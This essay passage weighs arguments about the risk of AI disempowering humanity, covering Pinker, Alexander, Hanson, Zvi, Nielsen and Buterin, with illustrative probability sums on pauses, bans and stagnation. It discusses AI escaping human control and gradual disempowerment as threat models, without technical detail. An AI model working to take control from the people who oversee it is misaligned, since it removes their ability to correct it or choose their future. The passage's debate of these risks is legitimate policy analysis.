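A more careful sceptic could question whether AI will ever be capable enough. Pinker has argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can go on increasing, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies by citing a study in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores across very different tests. He also recalls a joke paper that used the same kind of reasoning to "prove" that machines could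 never be larger than people, since a snake is long but thin and a bubble is wide but hollow. Yet a cruise ship is larger than a person. This reply is strong on capability but has much less bearing on control, since a machine can be cleverer than its owners and still do what they tell it.

Dung's argument for disempowerment, as Leong summarises it, has four substantive premises. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, all four are true with a probability of about 66%. If each is 50% likely, the figure is about 6%. Two people who both find every premise fairly plausible can therefore reach probabilities that differ by a factor of about ten.

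In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who once worked on AI, gives reasons why the evidence may never get much better. If people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take a superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, and those who can think of a workable route are reluctant to publish it. These points are true, but they would also excuse a lack of evidence if the fear were baseless. They are a reason not to demand a detailed scenario, but they don't justify a higher estimate of the risk.

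### If every generation loses control anyway

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that loss of control is unique to AI. In *AI is Acceleration*, he argues that most complaints about AI are really complaints about the future, which AI only brings closer. Descendants, he says, have always become powerful enough to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, and their values have always changed, even when their ancestors disapproved. Yet the ancestors usually made great sacrifices for them.

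If Hanson is right, the example overrates the human-led future. A woman born in 1750 might be appalled by much of what her descendants believe, and people today might feel the same about the year 3000. Someone who thinks that human values will drift a long way might score the human-led future at only 50 and a machine-led one at 40. A 10% chance of disempowerment then costs

0.10 × (50 − 40) = 1

instead of 10.

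The two cases still differ. Grandparents lose power to their grandchildren, but the grandchildren are people who get their own turn to decide, while after disempowerment no human generation gets a turn. Hanson's argument works for someone who cares only about whether today's values survive, but not for someone who wants the people alive at any given time to be able to choose.

In a lecture, Dean Ball of OpenAI described the industry's quiet expectation that human primacy will end. He allows that people might benefit tremendously if it does, but he doesn't count that outcome among the industry's positive visions, as he does fusion reactors and flying cars. So a person can be excited about new technology and still regard loss of control as an unsolved problem.

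### One dial or many

Zvi wants faster progress almost everywhere but makes an exception for AI that could escape human control. In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), he describes people who talk as if society had a single dial for progress, which it can only turn up or down. Anyone who believes this will resist every restriction on AI, because they would expect it to lead to less housing and less energy as well.

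Crawford partly agrees. He told Collier that there is "not a single dial of progress" and that people can and should steer which technologies they create. But he finds that advocates of steering rarely work out what to do in a particular field, and that without such detail they end up calling for a general slowdown or stop.

The exception is also large. People in 2021 could treat AI as one field among many, but a growing share of research in other fields now depends on it. Someone who wants faster medicine and slower AI has to specify which kinds of AI to slow down. A program that predicts protein shapes is unlikely to take over a government. A system that runs whole research projects on its own is more useful, but it is also much closer to what Zvi fears.

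Even people who rank loss of control first disagree about how to prevent it. Alexander supports a worldwide pause in AI development, but he objects to telling careful companies and countries to stop on their own while others continue, a policy he calls "SURA" ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). He fears that if no global agreement comes, they will have left the work to careless developers. Zvi disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He thinks that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and that those who quit and warn others make a global agreement more likely.

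Some invented odds show where they differ. There is a 10% chance of a global pause, which leads to a good outcome 90% of the time. Without a pause, things go well 50% of the time. If careful people stop alone, the chance of a pause rises to 15%, but the chance of success without one falls to 45%. The overall chance of a good outcome is

carry on: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 54%

stop alone: 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.45 ≈ 52%.

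If the chance of success without a pause is only 10%, and falls to 9% if careful people stop, then the overall chance of success is 18% if they carry on and about 21% if they stop. So the case for stopping gets stronger as success without a pause looks less likely. These sums leave out Zvi's moral point, which is that helping to build such a thing may be wrong even if somebody worse would do it instead.

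### Building the defences first

In 2002, Bostrom gave the idea of steering its best-known form, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. Collier recalls that Bostrom thought people might have to build advanced AI sooner so that it could protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. Few people who worry about AI would give that advice today. Crawford takes it as a warning about how hard it is to know in advance which technologies will be protective and which will be dangerous.

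In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen's examples suggest a partial answer, which is that people can still build defenses first, because the danger of an invention depends on what they already have when it arrives. Long-range nuclear missiles would be much less frightening in a world that had already built a reliable missile shield, and a virus that could devastate one population may hardly affect another that is immune.

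This doesn't work against everything. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Some of these might have no defence, so the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, turned the idea into a programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly as a reply to Andreessen. He calls it d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as clean indoor air, fast vaccines, secure software and better ways to check what is true. He thinks freedom does well where attack is difficult, as it has in mountainous Switzerland. Unlike a ban, his programme doesn't need a central authority to decide what everyone may build.

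In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough against superintelligence. Although he distrusts central control, he suggested giving the world a way to gain time in an emergency by cutting its industrial computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

Effective altruists and defenders of progress can also fund the same defensive technology without agreeing on the main threat. Collier and Crawford discuss far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs in indoor air. Effective altruists want it because it might stop an engineered plague, while Crawford wants it because it might nearly eliminate colds and flu.

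But nearly all of these defences are designed to stop an attacker. Clean air stops a virus and secure software stops an intruder, but neither would prevent a company from replacing its staff one department at a time, or a parliament from gradually losing its understanding of its own laws. Protecting against gradual disempowerment would require technologies like AI advisers that citizens can trust, or tools that let voters check what their governments' systems are doing. People have done much less work on these than on vaccines.

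Nielsen thinks the basic issue is how much power superintelligence confers, and that it matters less whether a human operator or the system itself holds that power. A perfectly obedient system could help a dictator or a doomsday cult do terrible harm. He also warns that technologies people hope will protect them from rogue AI could create new dangers of misuse. One example is a direct link between brains and computers, which Buterin had suggested as a way for people to keep up with machines.

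If Nielsen is right, a defender of progress who worked only on keeping AI obedient could succeed and still lose everything, because people could use obedient AI to cause destruction. That threat is separate from disempowerment and should be ranked with its own probability.

### What a permanent ban would cost

Measures against one of the two threats in the example can make the other worse. Suppose a ban on advanced AI removed the whole 10% risk of disempowerment but made permanent stagnation more likely. Each extra percentage point of stagnation risk lowers the expected value by 0.8. If v is 0, removing the risk of disempowerment adds 10, so the ban does more good than harm unless it raises the risk of stagnation by more than 12.5 points. If v is 80, the gain is only 2, and the limit falls to 2.5 points.

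How close a real ban would come to those limits depends on what it forbids. Someone who looks forward to superintelligence might say that under a permanent ban on AI smarter than people, humanity would never learn most of what there is to know or visit most of the places it could reach. That would be a real loss, particularly for those who, like Deutsch, think knowledge has no limit.

But a ban of this kind needn't mean stagnation. People discovered antibiotics, DNA and the expansion of the universe without any machine cleverer than themselves, and under the ban they would still have today's AI to help them. The comparison with childhood is also odd because children grow up by taking over decisions that adults used to make for them. If the alternative to the ban is a future in which machines decide everything, the people in that future would be the ones looked after forever. Anyone who prefers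 that future is choosing faster discovery over slower human progress.

Even a ban meant to be permanent would also be easier to reverse than a handover. A later generation that knew how to build safe superintelligence could repeal the ban, and humanity would have lost only the time in between. The main exception, which Crawford worries about, is that a worldwide authority that tracked every chip might become too powerful to abolish. Most people would then have lost control of the future to a small group. A defender of progress who supports a ban therefore has to ask who could remove its enforcers, as a supporter of handover has to ask about the machines.
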